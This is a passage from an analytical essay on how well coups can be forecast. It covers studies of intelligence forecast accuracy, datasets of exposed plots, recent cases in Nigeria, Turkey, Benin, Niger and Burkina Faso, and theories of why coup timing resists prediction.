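| Chile, September 1973 | The date, one day ahead | No known warning to Allende; successful coup |
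| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Plotters' names in June; approximate date on 17 August | Gorbachev dismissed the June warning; the coup failed after three days |
| Equatorial Guinea, March 2004 | Specific warning, from South Africa | Zimbabwe arrested the mercenaries |

### How accurate intelligence analysts are

A list of famous cases can't show how often analysts are right. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most intelligence organisations do not know this themselves, because they do not track whether their forecasts come true.

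A Canadian unit is an exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from its reports between March 2005 and December 2011. The forecasts came from teams that covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's leaders, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, so the analysts were at least working on coup-prone regions. (Barnes had previously worked for the unit.)

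The analysts gave each forecast a probability. In one report, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Subject experts later judged whether each event had happened. If a probability above 50% counts as a "yes", 94% of the forecasts were correct. The AUC-ROC was 0.940, compared with 0.81 for Beger and Ward's coup models. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909.

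The average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Mandel and Barnes split this into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is o(1 − o), where o is the share of events that happened. Someone who always gave this share as the probability would get a score equal to the variance. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that did not, and calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The analysts scored about 69% better than someone who knew only the base rate, while the useful list of 32 countries in the earlier example scored less than 3% better.

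But the Canadian questions differed from questions about coups in how often the events happened. A variance of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, since both shares give the same variance. For coup attempts, always forecasting the 1.2% base rate scores 0.012, so a score of 0.074, which is excellent for the Canadian questions, would be about six times worse than that.

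Suppose the analysts could recognise 94% of the countries about to have a coup attempt and 94% of those that were not. Among 160 countries, they would catch 1.8 of the 1.9 attempts in an average year and raise about 9.5 false alarms. Their precision would be 16%, more than three times that of the list of 32. This would be a very good result even though most of the alarms would be false, but there is no evidence that the analysts could forecast coups this accurately.

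There is some reason to think they could not. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had found that political experts forecast poorly, and Barbara Mellers argued in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that the Canadian questions may have been easy. They noted that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. The analysts had an almost perfect score on over half of the forecasts, which an analyst can achieve by repeatedly saying that two hostile countries will probably not go to war this year.

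Mandel and Barnes asked experts to rate how difficult the questions were, and the analysts still had an AUC-ROC of 0.913 on the harder ones. But the experts rated the questions after the answers were known, which can make a question seem easier. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the questions were being compared with, since the "harder" ones might still have been easier than those in Tetlock's earlier research.

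Their other objection, which matters even more for coups, is that the Brier score penalises a missed event and a false alarm equally if the probabilities were equally far off. An analyst can therefore miss the one event that mattered and still score very well. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of an analyst whose only error was missing World War III.

The Canadian analysts' main weakness was underconfidence. Events that they called likely happened even more often than they had said, and events that they called unlikely happened even less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by making the probabilities more extreme:

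t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one and a is 2.2. A forecast of 75% becomes about 92%, and one of 10% becomes about 0.8%. The correction reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The value 2.2 was chosen because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

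Applying this correction to coup forecasts could dangerously weaken warnings. A 10% chance of a coup within a year is several times the base rate even for many fragile countries. The formula would cut it to below the world average, and the simplified scale that Mandel and Barnes suggest for practical use would reduce it to zero. The correction suits questions on which analysts know more than they admit, but the evidence from Niger suggests that they often know a coup is a risk without knowing about a specific plot.

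The study also leaves out some forecasts that resemble typical coup warnings. About 16% had no numerical probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Another 20% of those with numbers were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes found that these omissions had little effect on the overall result. The average Brier score rose to 0.097 when they counted the unnumbered forecasts as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave the unclear outcomes partial credit. But a warning that the army "could" intervene is hard to score, and a service can claim afterwards that it was right whatever happens.

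Mandel and Barnes break down their results by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but they don't report results separately for coups or political instability. Nobody appears to have published accuracy scores for any intelligence service's own warnings of these events. The CIA-funded Task Force forecasts can be scored, but they came from statistical models.

### Which warnings become public

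The published cases are a biased sample of what services knew. The Pike Committee examined six foreign events to assess intelligence performance, and every one of its headings describes a failure or a breakdown. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says one of its case studies is about US officials caught by surprise. Choosing surprises is sensible when the aim is to fix what went wrong, but cases chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how often the CIA was right.

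Even investigators who can demand documents see only part of the record. Gregory Rushford, who worked for the committee, summed up the experience with Woodrow Wilson's remark that congressional investigations offer only "a glimpse of the inside of a small province" of government.

Successful warnings are much more likely to stay secret. Publishing one could expose the informer, who may still be serving in the same army. The French officials at the 2023 hearing said they would disclose nothing classified because they had to protect their sources. If a warning leads a president to transfer a disloyal colonel, there may be no coup, and so no inquiry into what the service knew.

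If failures are disclosed more often than successes, the public record could greatly understate how often intelligence services warned of coups. A service that gives a specific warning of 10 coups and misses another 10 has a recall of 50%. But if inquiries later reveal eight of the misses and only one of the successful warnings, the service will appear to have warned of one coup in nine.

Some biases work in the other direction. People who gave good warnings like to write about them, and much of what is known about the warnings of 1958 and 1991 comes from the memoirs of King Hussein, Matlock and Gates. Emié mentioned his January report only when his job was in danger. Hindsight may also make signs and warnings, including the "clear signs" in Cyprus, seem clearer than they were.

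The published cases cannot show whether intelligence services are generally better or worse at anticipating coups than they appear. They are more useful for showing where warnings fail. Iraq's chief of staff did not believe the warning he received, and Gorbachev could not tell a premature warning from a false one.

A service may also have reason to keep quiet about a coup it would welcome. In a report to Congress in 2000, the CIA acknowledged that it had known about the plotting in Chile and had been collecting intelligence from some of the plotters. It said it had not instigated the coup but had probably appeared to condone it. If its cables had stayed secret, a historian might have listed Chile as a case in which the CIA had no specific warning. The Pike Committee similarly asked whether the CIA had been behind the coup in Cyprus, whose signs it had supposedly overlooked. Outsiders who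 know only that a service gave no warning cannot tell whether it missed the plot or chose not to mention it.

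## Plots uncovered by the governments they targeted

A government that learns of a plot against itself has a stronger reason to act than a foreign intelligence service does. It usually arrests people, which is hard to hide, and researchers have compiled lists of plots from news of these arrests. The lists show that governments expose many plots, but not what share of all plots they find.

### Lists of plots

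The Cline Center at the University of Illinois counts a coup as a conspiracy if it is "a plot that is discovered and disrupted in the planning stages", according to Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event. Its February 2026 edition has 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. Successes and failures together make 880 attempts, so there is about one exposed plot for every three attempts. (Powell and Thyne have only about 495 attempts, partly because the Cline Center also includes self-coups and some takeovers by rebels.)

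The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, includes plots in its list of coups. Its *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) defines a "coup plot" as a thwarted plot that government officials reported, and an "alleged coup plot" as one that officials announced with less formal legal proceedings. Marshall and Marshall warn that authorities often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. They are confident that their list includes every successful coup and consider their coverage of failed attempts good, but they call their coverage of plots "more questionable". The list now runs to 2021 (Center for Systemic Peace, *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021*).

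*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, which records who carried out each coup and what they wanted. Colpus covers only successful and failed coups, not plots, but it is a useful check on the number of attempts.

Two older datasets cover parts of Africa. *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003), by Patrick McGowan, counts 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa. *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* covers only West Africa and counts 44 successes, 43 failures and at least 82 plots.

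Ben Hammou and colleagues made the most thorough search, but only for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. While compiling their list, they ignored existing datasets and instead searched newspapers in Arabic and English, memoirs, academic histories and declassified British and American files. They found 22 coup attempts and 40 plots.

| List | Attempts | Plots | Plots per attempt | Plots as a share of the total |
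|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, world, 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 281 | 0.3 | 24% |
| McGowan, sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 188 | 139 | 0.7 | 43% |
| *Coups and Conflict in West Africa*, to 2004 | 87 | 82 or more | 0.9 | 49% |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues, three Arab countries, 1949–68 | 22 | 40 | 1.8 | 65% |

The shares in the last column range from a quarter to two-thirds. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between regions and periods, but much of it comes from how hard the researchers looked, so the column doesn't reliably measure how often governments detect plots. For the same three Arab countries and the same years, the Center for Systemic Peace and the Cline Center each recorded 6 plots, but the former recorded 10 attempts and the latter 17.

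The number of attempts is much more certain than the number of plots. Colpus also lists 22 attempts for these countries, although the two lists disagree about some events. Western newspapers reported all 12 of Syria's successful coups. But the New York Times or Keesing's, a digest of world news, reported only five of the 13 Syrian plots that Ben Hammou and colleagues date to 1949–60, and earlier datasets included only three.

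Applying the Cline Center's miss rate in these three countries to the whole world would give a total of nearly 1,900 plots since 1945, but this is far too crude to use as an estimate because a plot in Damascus in 1950 was probably harder to learn about from abroad than one in Nigeria today. The Cline Center's own count is still rising quickly, from 205 conspiracies in an earlier edition, which ran to 2023, to 281 in the current one. Of the 161 events of all kinds added since that edition, 113 came from other researchers' lists and 48 from the center's annual review of possible new cases.

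Researchers also revise and dispute whether an event was a plot or an attempt. The Cline Center first classed an event in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later as a conspiracy. Colpus lists an episode in Syria in August 1968 as a plot, on the grounds that the reports of an attempt came from a single Lebanese newspaper more than a week later. Ben Hammou and colleagues count it as an attempt, having found that several newspapers in the region covered it at the time, including one that described fighting between army units in Aleppo.

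### Why the share is not a detection rate

A true detection rate would divide the plots that a government found by all the plots against it. The lists get both numbers wrong.

Nearly all abandoned plots are missing from the denominator, and the few that researchers include cause a different problem. Ben Hammou and colleagues also count plots that the conspirators abandoned and then discussed openly years later, so their 40 plots may include some that no government ever found.

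Some of the exposed plots counted in the numerator never existed. Powell and Thyne quote the political scientist Harvey Kebschull, who wrote that an announced plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that gives a regime an excuse to declare emergency rule or suppress a particular group. The Cline Center's two-source rule is weak protection against this, because two newspapers can repeat the same government announcement. The Center for Systemic Peace's separate category for alleged plots helps more, but it depends partly on how formal the legal proceedings were, and a government willing to invent a plot may also be willing to hold a trial.

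Other errors make governments look worse at detecting plots than they are. A president who hears of a plot may retire the officers involved without saying why, so no list will include the plot. A government may also discover a plot too late to prevent the attempt, and lists then record the event only as an attempt, without counting the discovery.

A rough calculation with the Cline Center's figures shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that a fifth of the 281 exposed plots were invented, which leaves 225, and that for each of the 880 attempts there was another plot that the conspirators abandoned unnoticed. Then governments foiled

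225 / (225 + 880 + 880) = 11%

of all plots, less than half of the 24% in the table. If they also foiled another 225 in secret, the share rises to 20%. Nobody knows the right values for any of these assumptions, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Ben Hammou and colleagues found about one plot per attempt in Syria (19 plots and 18 attempts), six in Jordan (12 and 2) and between four and five in Saudi Arabia (9 and 2). Scholars often praise the two monarchies for avoiding the coups that overthrew their neighbours' governments. These figures suggest that this was not for lack of people who wanted to try. The monarchies' security services may have been better at finding plots, plotters there may have been more likely to lose their nerve, or the kings may have announced more plots that weren't real.

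The models of country risk described earlier would perform poorly for such countries, because they are trained on coup attempts. Neither the Cline Center nor the Center for Systemic Peace counts any of the nine Saudi plots, so in their data Saudi Arabia in those years looks like a country where nobody was plotting.

### The alleged plot in Nigeria

The alleged plot against President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria in 2025 is unusually well documented. According to the newspaper Premium Times, an army officer who knew about it contacted the chief of army staff, Olufemi Oluyede, in late September. The officer reportedly feared being implicated as an accessory to treason if he stayed silent. Around the same time, the State Security Service (SSS), the domestic intelligence agency, learned separately that serving officers were plotting, and its director briefed Oluyede in person. Premium Times does not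 say how the SSS found out, so it may have had an informer too.

Events then moved quickly, although the public learned little for months:

- **29 September.** The army arrested Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, the alleged leader. He had come to a barracks in the belief that Oluyede wanted to discuss his promotion.
- **30 September.** The army and the SSS arrested other suspects around the country while Tinubu, who had not yet heard of the plot, was travelling to Imo State. Once he knew, he cancelled the next day's Independence Day parade.
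- **4 October.** The Defence Headquarters said that it was investigating officers for indiscipline, and linked their grievances to stalled careers and failed promotion exams.
- **18 October.** It described the investigation, which by then covered 16 officers, as routine.
- **26 January 2026.** It acknowledged for the first time that officers had plotted to overthrow the government.

In July and August 2026, Premium Times published 16 articles based on about 7,400 pages of investigation records. Its *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026) says Ma'aji told investigators that he decided to revive a movement to change the government partly because he had failed to become a brigadier general in 2023 and 2024. He also cited insecurity, corruption and the poor treatment of soldiers. In his handwritten notes, he proposed a committee to review Tinubu's unpopular removal of the fuel subsidy.

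All of this remains an allegation. Premium Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 six men, including retired officers and a police officer, faced charges of treason, terrorism and money laundering in the Federal High Court, and 36 serving members of the armed forces were before a court martial. The accounts of what they planned may be slanted or incomplete, because investigators assembled the records to prosecute the suspects, and the suspects made their statements to those investigators.

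Many Nigerians initially dismissed the plot as a ruse, but Nigeria's military spent almost four months denying it, which is some evidence that it wasn't one. A government that invents a plot to justify a crackdown wants people to believe in it. The denials make more sense if the plot was real and the military was embarrassed by it, or feared that other officers would try the same. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the plot was, since a government can be embarrassed by a plot that was never likely to succeed.

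The danger is hard to judge. Premium Times' sources say the conspirators meant to kill the president, the vice-president and the leaders of both houses of parliament at the same time, and were waiting for a day when all four would be in the country. They had no fixed date, so nobody can say how long before the coup the arrests came. The coup might also never have happened. One alleged participant called Ma'aji a "joker" because he had not delivered the logistics.

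The plot had nevertheless stayed secret for a long time. The alleged conspirators exchanged messages for months, and 42 people have been put on trial. Even if only half of them knew about the plot, 21 people kept it secret.

The Nigerian case also shows how late a plot can enter the data. The Center for Systemic Peace counts plots that government officials report. Nigerian officials were still denying this one at the end of 2025, so a researcher who applied the rule strictly would have recorded nothing for Nigeria that year and had to add the plot later.

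### Attempts that nobody prevented

In Turkey in July 2016, an informer came forward too late to prevent a coup attempt. According to Turkish officials, an army major went to the national intelligence service in Ankara on the afternoon of 15 July and reported a plan to seize its chief, Hakan Fidan. Within hours, the general staff had grounded military flights and ordered tanks to stay in their barracks. The plotters had reportedly intended to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July, but they moved that evening instead and had failed by morning.

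The tip-off therefore came about 12 hours before the planned start. It may well have helped the government survive, because the plotters had to act while people were still awake and could come out to resist them. But the informer had reported a plan to abduct one official, and the intelligence service still had to work out that the abduction was part of a much larger plot. Every dataset lists the event as a failed attempt, so a count of plots does not reflect what Turkey's government learned that afternoon.

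Nobody appears to have reported a warning before the coup attempt in Benin on 7 December 2025. Soldiers calling themselves the "Military Committee for Renewal" announced that they had taken power, but the presidential guard and foreign partners defeated them within hours. Nigeria, France and an ECOWAS task force helped, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025).

In the article, Beverly Ochieng, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says this was probably the first coup to be "successfully defused, just at the point when it was happening". That can't be literally true, since about half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, but she may have meant that outside help had not worked so quickly before. A government can defeat a plot it did not detect if it has enough loyal soldiers near the palace when the shooting starts.

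Ochieng also named Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad, Ivory Coast and Guinea as vulnerable. Niger had a coup attempt less than nine months later, on 29 August 2026. Her risk warning was correct, but it was easy to make because soldiers already ruled most of the countries she named.

Soldiers in Niger seized an air base at the capital's airport and attacked the presidential palace and the national television station. Russian troops helped drive them out of the base, reportedly with explosive drones. The defence ministry called the violence a "spontaneous outburst" by soldiers who had broken military rules, which would mean there was no plot to detect. But in RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), the researcher Yvan Guichaoua says he leans towards calling it an attempted coup, because the palace, the television station and the airport have been classic coup targets for decades.

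His explanation is more plausible. Soldiers who lose their temper over barracks conditions might seize their own base, but they are less likely to attack the palace and the television station on the same day without discussing it first. The official media also undermined the ministry's version by suggesting that France had inspired the attackers. Unlike governments that have had a reason to invent plots, this one had a reason to play one down, because an organised revolt would suggest that General Tchiani was losing control of his army.

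Channels loyal to Bazoum, the deposed president, had regularly reported protests in the barracks. Guichaoua says that people wondered each time whether the anger would turn into a coup attempt, and this was the first time it did. A government that raised the alarm over every such report would have had many false alarms, and the channels had an obvious interest in making Tchiani look weak.

The junta survived mainly because the presidential guard, its most loyal unit, was too strong for the attackers. Its survival depended on luck as well as preparation, since a presidential guard can turn on its own government, as Niger's did when it carried out the 2023 coup.

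### An unverified plot in Burkina Faso

Outsiders often can't tell whether a foiled plot was real, especially in the first few days. On the night of 3 January 2026, Burkina Faso's security forces reportedly stopped a coup against its military ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Regional news outlets said timely intelligence had led to several arrests. The alleged mastermind, an associate of Paul-Henri Damiba, whom Traoré overthrew in 2022, reportedly had incriminating evidence on his phone.

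As of 5 January, however, the government had issued no formal statement, and the BBC, Reuters and Al Jazeera had not reported the story, according to News Ghana (2026). Some accounts described soldiers and civilians preparing to seize key institutions, while a pro-Traoré campaign group blamed foreign mercenaries led by Damiba. Powell and Thyne would not count an attack by foreign mercenaries as a coup attempt.

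Another plot was quite likely, since Burkina Faso had had two successful coups in 2022 and a failed attempt in September 2023. But there were good reasons to doubt this story. The fact-checking organisation Dubawa had documented several fabricated stories about coups in Burkina Faso during 2025, including a deepfake video of a military attaché who supposedly exposed a plot. Traoré benefits from such stories whether or not he starts them. Hundreds of his supporters came out that night to guard roundabouts and public squares against a coup.

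More coverage might not have settled the matter. In April 2025, the government arrested several officers amid rumours of a coup and accused neighbouring Ivory Coast of sheltering plotters, which Ivorian officials denied. A formal statement confirms that the government is making an accusation but does not independently verify it. Independent evidence would have to come from a source such as an open trial or a participant who had fled the country and had no reason to please either side.

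### How plots come to light

The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | How the plot came to light | Time before the planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2025 | An informer; separate SSS intelligence of an unknown kind | Unknown, as no date was set | Arrests; trials under way in July 2026 |
| Turkey, 2016 | An informer | About 12 hours | Plotters moved early and failed |
| Benin, 2025 | Visible movement; no known warning | None | Attempt failed within hours |
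| Niger, 2026 | Visible movement; no known warning | None | Attempt failed |
| Burkina Faso, 2026 | Reportedly intelligence, unverified | Unknown | Reported arrests |

Informers exposed the only two of the five plots for which it is known both that the government found out in advance and how it did so. None of the five is known to have been discovered through intercepted communications, although the SSS's intelligence in Nigeria or the reported intelligence in Burkina Faso could have come from intercepts. Two cases are too few to show that informers expose most detected plots, because even if they exposed only half, there would be a 25% chance that both cases would involve one.

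Informers probably matter a great deal, because a security service can't read every officer's messages and has to know whom to watch. The investigation records in Nigeria include bank and hotel records, chat exchanges and receipts. Much of this evidence must have existed while the alleged plot was still going on, but it was of little use until someone gave the authorities a name. An informer can also explain the purpose of a meeting that looks innocent in hotel records.

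Fear can also lead people who know of a plot to inform the government. An officer who learns of a plot but neither joins nor reports it risks prosecution if it fails, and he may expect it to fail if he thinks someone else will talk. The Nigerian officer reportedly informed for this reason, which did not require him to like the president or disapprove of the coup. Each new recruit is another possible informer, so plotters have a strong reason to keep the group small.

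Informers may seem more important in uncovering plots than they are. A service that intercepts an officer's calls may credit an unnamed source so that other officers keep using their phones. Trials also tend to highlight informers because they rely on witnesses, and plots that a government stops quietly, such as by transferring a colonel, never reach court. But services also hide real informers to protect them, which can make informers seem less important than they are.

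There appears to be no larger sample that could settle the question. The Center for Systemic Peace records the date, leader, deaths and outcome of each event, and the Cline Center records the type of plotter, foreign involvement and what happened to the leader, but neither records how the government discovered a plot. Chin, Wright and Carter's *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups D'état* (2022) contains a narrative of every coup attempt from 1946 to 2021, so a researcher could use it to find out how often a government had some warning of an attempt. It would be less useful for studying plots that never became attempts.

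The 40 plots in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia might be a better place to start. Memoirs and declassified files are more likely than newspapers to identify who talked, and after more than half a century there is less reason to protect those people. The sample would still be small and would leave out plots that nobody wrote about. It would also predate mobile phones, when governments had much less electronic surveillance to use instead of informers.

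## Why the timing of a coup is hard to predict

Forecasters using methods as different as Ulfelder's models and French intelligence have got the country right but not the date, so the difficulty may come partly from the nature of coups and not only from poor data. Scholars have proposed several reasons: rulers stop the plots they can see, soldiers wait to find out who is winning, people hide their discontent, and large plots leak. Better information would reduce some of these problems, but others would limit even a very well-informed forecaster.

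### Rulers stop the plots they can see

A ruler who sees a coup coming will usually try to prevent it, so the coups that happen are disproportionately ones he did not foresee. Outsiders, who generally know less than he does, probably did not foresee them either.

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) makes the best-known argument of this kind, about wars. War is destructive, so two governments that knew how a war between them would end could agree on that outcome without fighting. In Gartzke's example, two states compete for $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each state at least $31 is better for both than fighting. They fight only if one demands too much because it does not know how much a war would cost the other, and the other has a reason to bluff about that cost.

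When two governments bargain over a dispute, their offers already reflect everything they know about each other. Whether they fight then depends on what they don't know, so a researcher who knows no more than they do can't predict it. Researchers can rule out the many pairs of states that have no reason or no means to fight, but Gartzke argues that predictions about the remaining pairs will probably be little better than chance.

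He originally put the chance of war in his example at 50%, which was a mistake. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, point out that the state making the demand also has to consider its own costs, so it demands less. If the other state's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to C dollars, the chance of war is

1/2 − 10/C

The chance of war is 30% if C is $50 and zero if C is $20. The correction makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know these costs and so cannot say what share of crises should end in war. It also does not make individual wars easier to predict. Someone who knew that the chance was exactly 30% still could not tell which crises would end in war. Ward and Beger make a similar point about coups: ten countries that each have a 10% risk should have one attempt among them on average, but nobody can tell from the forecast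 which country it will be in.

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) apply the selection argument to coups. They expect coups to be hard to predict because a ruler who could see signs of one should already have purged disloyal supporters. To test this indirectly, they estimated each leader's risk of a coup or revolution from the leader's health and experience, the economy and the country's institutions. The estimated risk predicted later institutional changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. This fits the idea that leaders act on threats early, though some of the risk factors, such as a weak economy, might also change institutions for other reasons.

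The comparison with war applies best when a ruler knows which officers are dangerous and can offer them something. Rajoelina's favours to his officers in Madagascar may be an example. If those favours prevented a coup in 2013, Ulfelder's forecast was right about the danger even though it counted as a false alarm.

Gartzke's argument about why wars are hard to predict applies less well to coups in some respects. Rival states know about each other, whereas plotters hide the whole plot. This secrecy makes a coup harder for the ruler to detect, but it also means that there is a definite fact to discover. Gartzke allows that someone with access to what each side is hiding might be able to predict a war.

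The other difference is that a ruler and a general cannot easily make a binding deal. A president who promises to keep a general in his job can dismiss him a month later. Gartzke thinks such problems rarely cause wars between states, but he notes that they seem more important in civil wars, and coups are probably closer to civil wars in this respect. An officer who expects to lose his position on a known date has a reason to act before then, whatever anyone offers him. The timing of some coups should therefore be easier to predict than Gartzke's argument implies. In 1991, for example, the Soviet hardliners had to act before a treaty signing.

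Rulers who see signs of a coup also don't always dare to act on them. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 and lost power within hours. Sudduth (2016) uses such cases in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* to argue that dictators purge their rivals when the threat of a coup is low.

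In Sudduth's model, officers compare their chance of succeeding in a coup now with the chance they would have after a purge. If the chance is 20% now and would rise to 40% next year without a purge, the ruler can dismiss enough officers to keep it at 20%, and the others gain nothing by acting immediately. But if the chance is already 40% and would stay there, any purge gives the officers a reason to strike first. Sudduth tested this with data on military purges under 438 authoritarian leaders between 1969 and 2003, and found that leaders who had just come to power in a coup were especially likely to purge.

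A ruler in serious danger may therefore recognise the threat and leave the officers in place, in which case outsiders could recognise it too. This weakens the selection argument, but perhaps not by much. In Sudduth's model, everyone knows how strong everyone else is, so the ruler always stops short of provoking a coup and no coup ever happens, but real rulers misjudge how far they can go. On that reading, Obote and Sharif fell because of an error they could not have predicted themselves, as did President Bazoum when he prepared to dismiss General Tchiani.

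The selection argument does not fit the coups in Iraq in 1958 or the Soviet Union in 1991, whose governments received warnings and dismissed them.

In Turkey in 2016, an informer's tip-off changed when the coup attempt began but did not prevent it, so even someone who knew the plotters' whole plan would have expected it at the wrong time.

### Soldiers join the side they expect to win

Even plotters do not know whether the rest of the army will follow them. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The book draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to his U.S. Naval War College faculty page.

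Suppose a colonel who joins a winning coup gains W, and one who joins a losing coup loses L. If he gets nothing by staying out, he should join when his estimate of the coup's chance of success is above

L / (W + L)

Suppose a colonel expects promotion if he joins a coup that succeeds and prison if he joins one that fails. If prison would be three times as bad for him as promotion would be good, he will join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75%. A convincing radio broadcast could persuade him to join by raising his estimate from 70% to 80%, and his decision then changes the odds for the next colonel.

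According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. In the Soviet coup of 1991, which Singh also studied, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters, who came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament. A forecaster who had known the plotters' names and the exact date still could not have known that they would back down.

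Orbach accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh is too dismissive of ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides considered divine, ordered the army to put the rebels down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Luttwak also writes, in the new preface to *Coup d'État* (2016), a handbook on coups first published in the 1960s, that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station".

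In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own research. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the broadcasts and had discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested the plotters. These cases suggest that soldiers' expectations depend on more than the plotters' message. They don't make the outcome much easier to predict, because a forecaster would have had to foresee the emperor's order or the phone call.

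Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, so knowing the plotters' rank would help predict the outcome. His theory mainly explains why some attempts succeed, but it also bears on timing because, before anyone acts, potential plotters make the same calculation about what other officers will do. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers want to rebel only if others will, and the model has more than one equilibrium. An army could therefore stay quiet for years because each officer expects the others to stay quiet, and data on pay or casualties would not show when that expectation was about to change.

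Little also argues that a regime that has survived earlier coup attempts looks strong, which discourages new ones. This seems to conflict with the statistical finding that a recent coup raises the risk of another. Both could be true, because the statistics include successful coups and countries with many failed attempts tend to have other problems that encourage coups.

Protests could change officers' expectations, and outsiders can observe them. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model a protest as a public signal. After a demonstration in the capital, every general knows that the others have seen it too, whereas a secret report on the president's unpopularity reaches only one of them. Elites therefore "overreact" to protests, giving them more weight than their information alone would justify. Casper and Tyson also find that protests have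 a larger effect on coups where the media are free.

*Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, a study of protests and coups from 1951 to 2005, similarly predicts that protests matter most when they are nonviolent or near the capital. Peace Science Digest concludes that monitoring such protests could help predict coups. Madagascar's 2025 coup followed mass protests, but Niger's 2023 coup did not. The practical gain is also limited, because even if mass protests made a coup ten times as likely, a country with the recent average risk of 0.1% a month would have only a 1% chance of a coup that month.

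Coups abroad might work as a signal in the same way, but Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, sees no evidence of this. He attributes nine attempts in twelve months to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. Chance alone is a weak explanation unless the underlying risk had risen, because at the 2010s average of three attempts a year, the probability of nine or more in a given year is about 0.4%. A shared cause, such as weaker international opposition to coups, could produce a cluster without contagion, and Singh thinks norms against coups have eroded.

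### People who hide their discontent

The economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions surprise even the people who make them because nobody knows how many others would join a revolt. People who dislike a government often pretend to support it, since opposition is dangerous. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said they had expected, a year earlier, that there would be a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

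Kuran illustrates this with ten people who each have a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before they will join in:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a society of ten people, one person protests alone. That is 10% of the society, which is not enough for anyone else to join. Each person has a threshold, the share of people who must already be protesting before they will join. If the second person's threshold were 10% instead of 20%, they would join, which would bring in the third, and so on until nine of the ten were protesting. The two societies differ only in one person's threshold and look the same until the revolt begins. To predict the revolt, a forecaster would have to know everyone's threshold fairly exactly, including those of people who may not know their own.

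This fits the Iranian revolution, which the CIA failed to foresee. It may also fit coups that grow out of mutinies. The DGSE's deputy head said these had surprised even the people who carried them out.

This explanation fits long-planned coups less well, because the planners, at least, know what they want. But a coup that looks spontaneous may have a long history that its participants prefer not to mention. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls interviewing plotters who convincingly described their coup as a response to an elected leader's undemocratic actions. He later learned that they had begun plotting a coup, or at least considering one, years earlier.

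### Every recruit is a risk

Plotters need other people, any of whom might talk. In his *Discourses* (book III, chapter 6), written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli thought that a conspiracy known to more than three or four people was almost certain to come out, through treachery or carelessness. He advised plotters to tell their accomplices only at the last moment. He praised Nelematus, who gathered friends to overthrow the tyrant Aristotimus. When some asked for time to think, Nelematus locked the doors and threatened to hand them over to the tyrant unless they acted at once.

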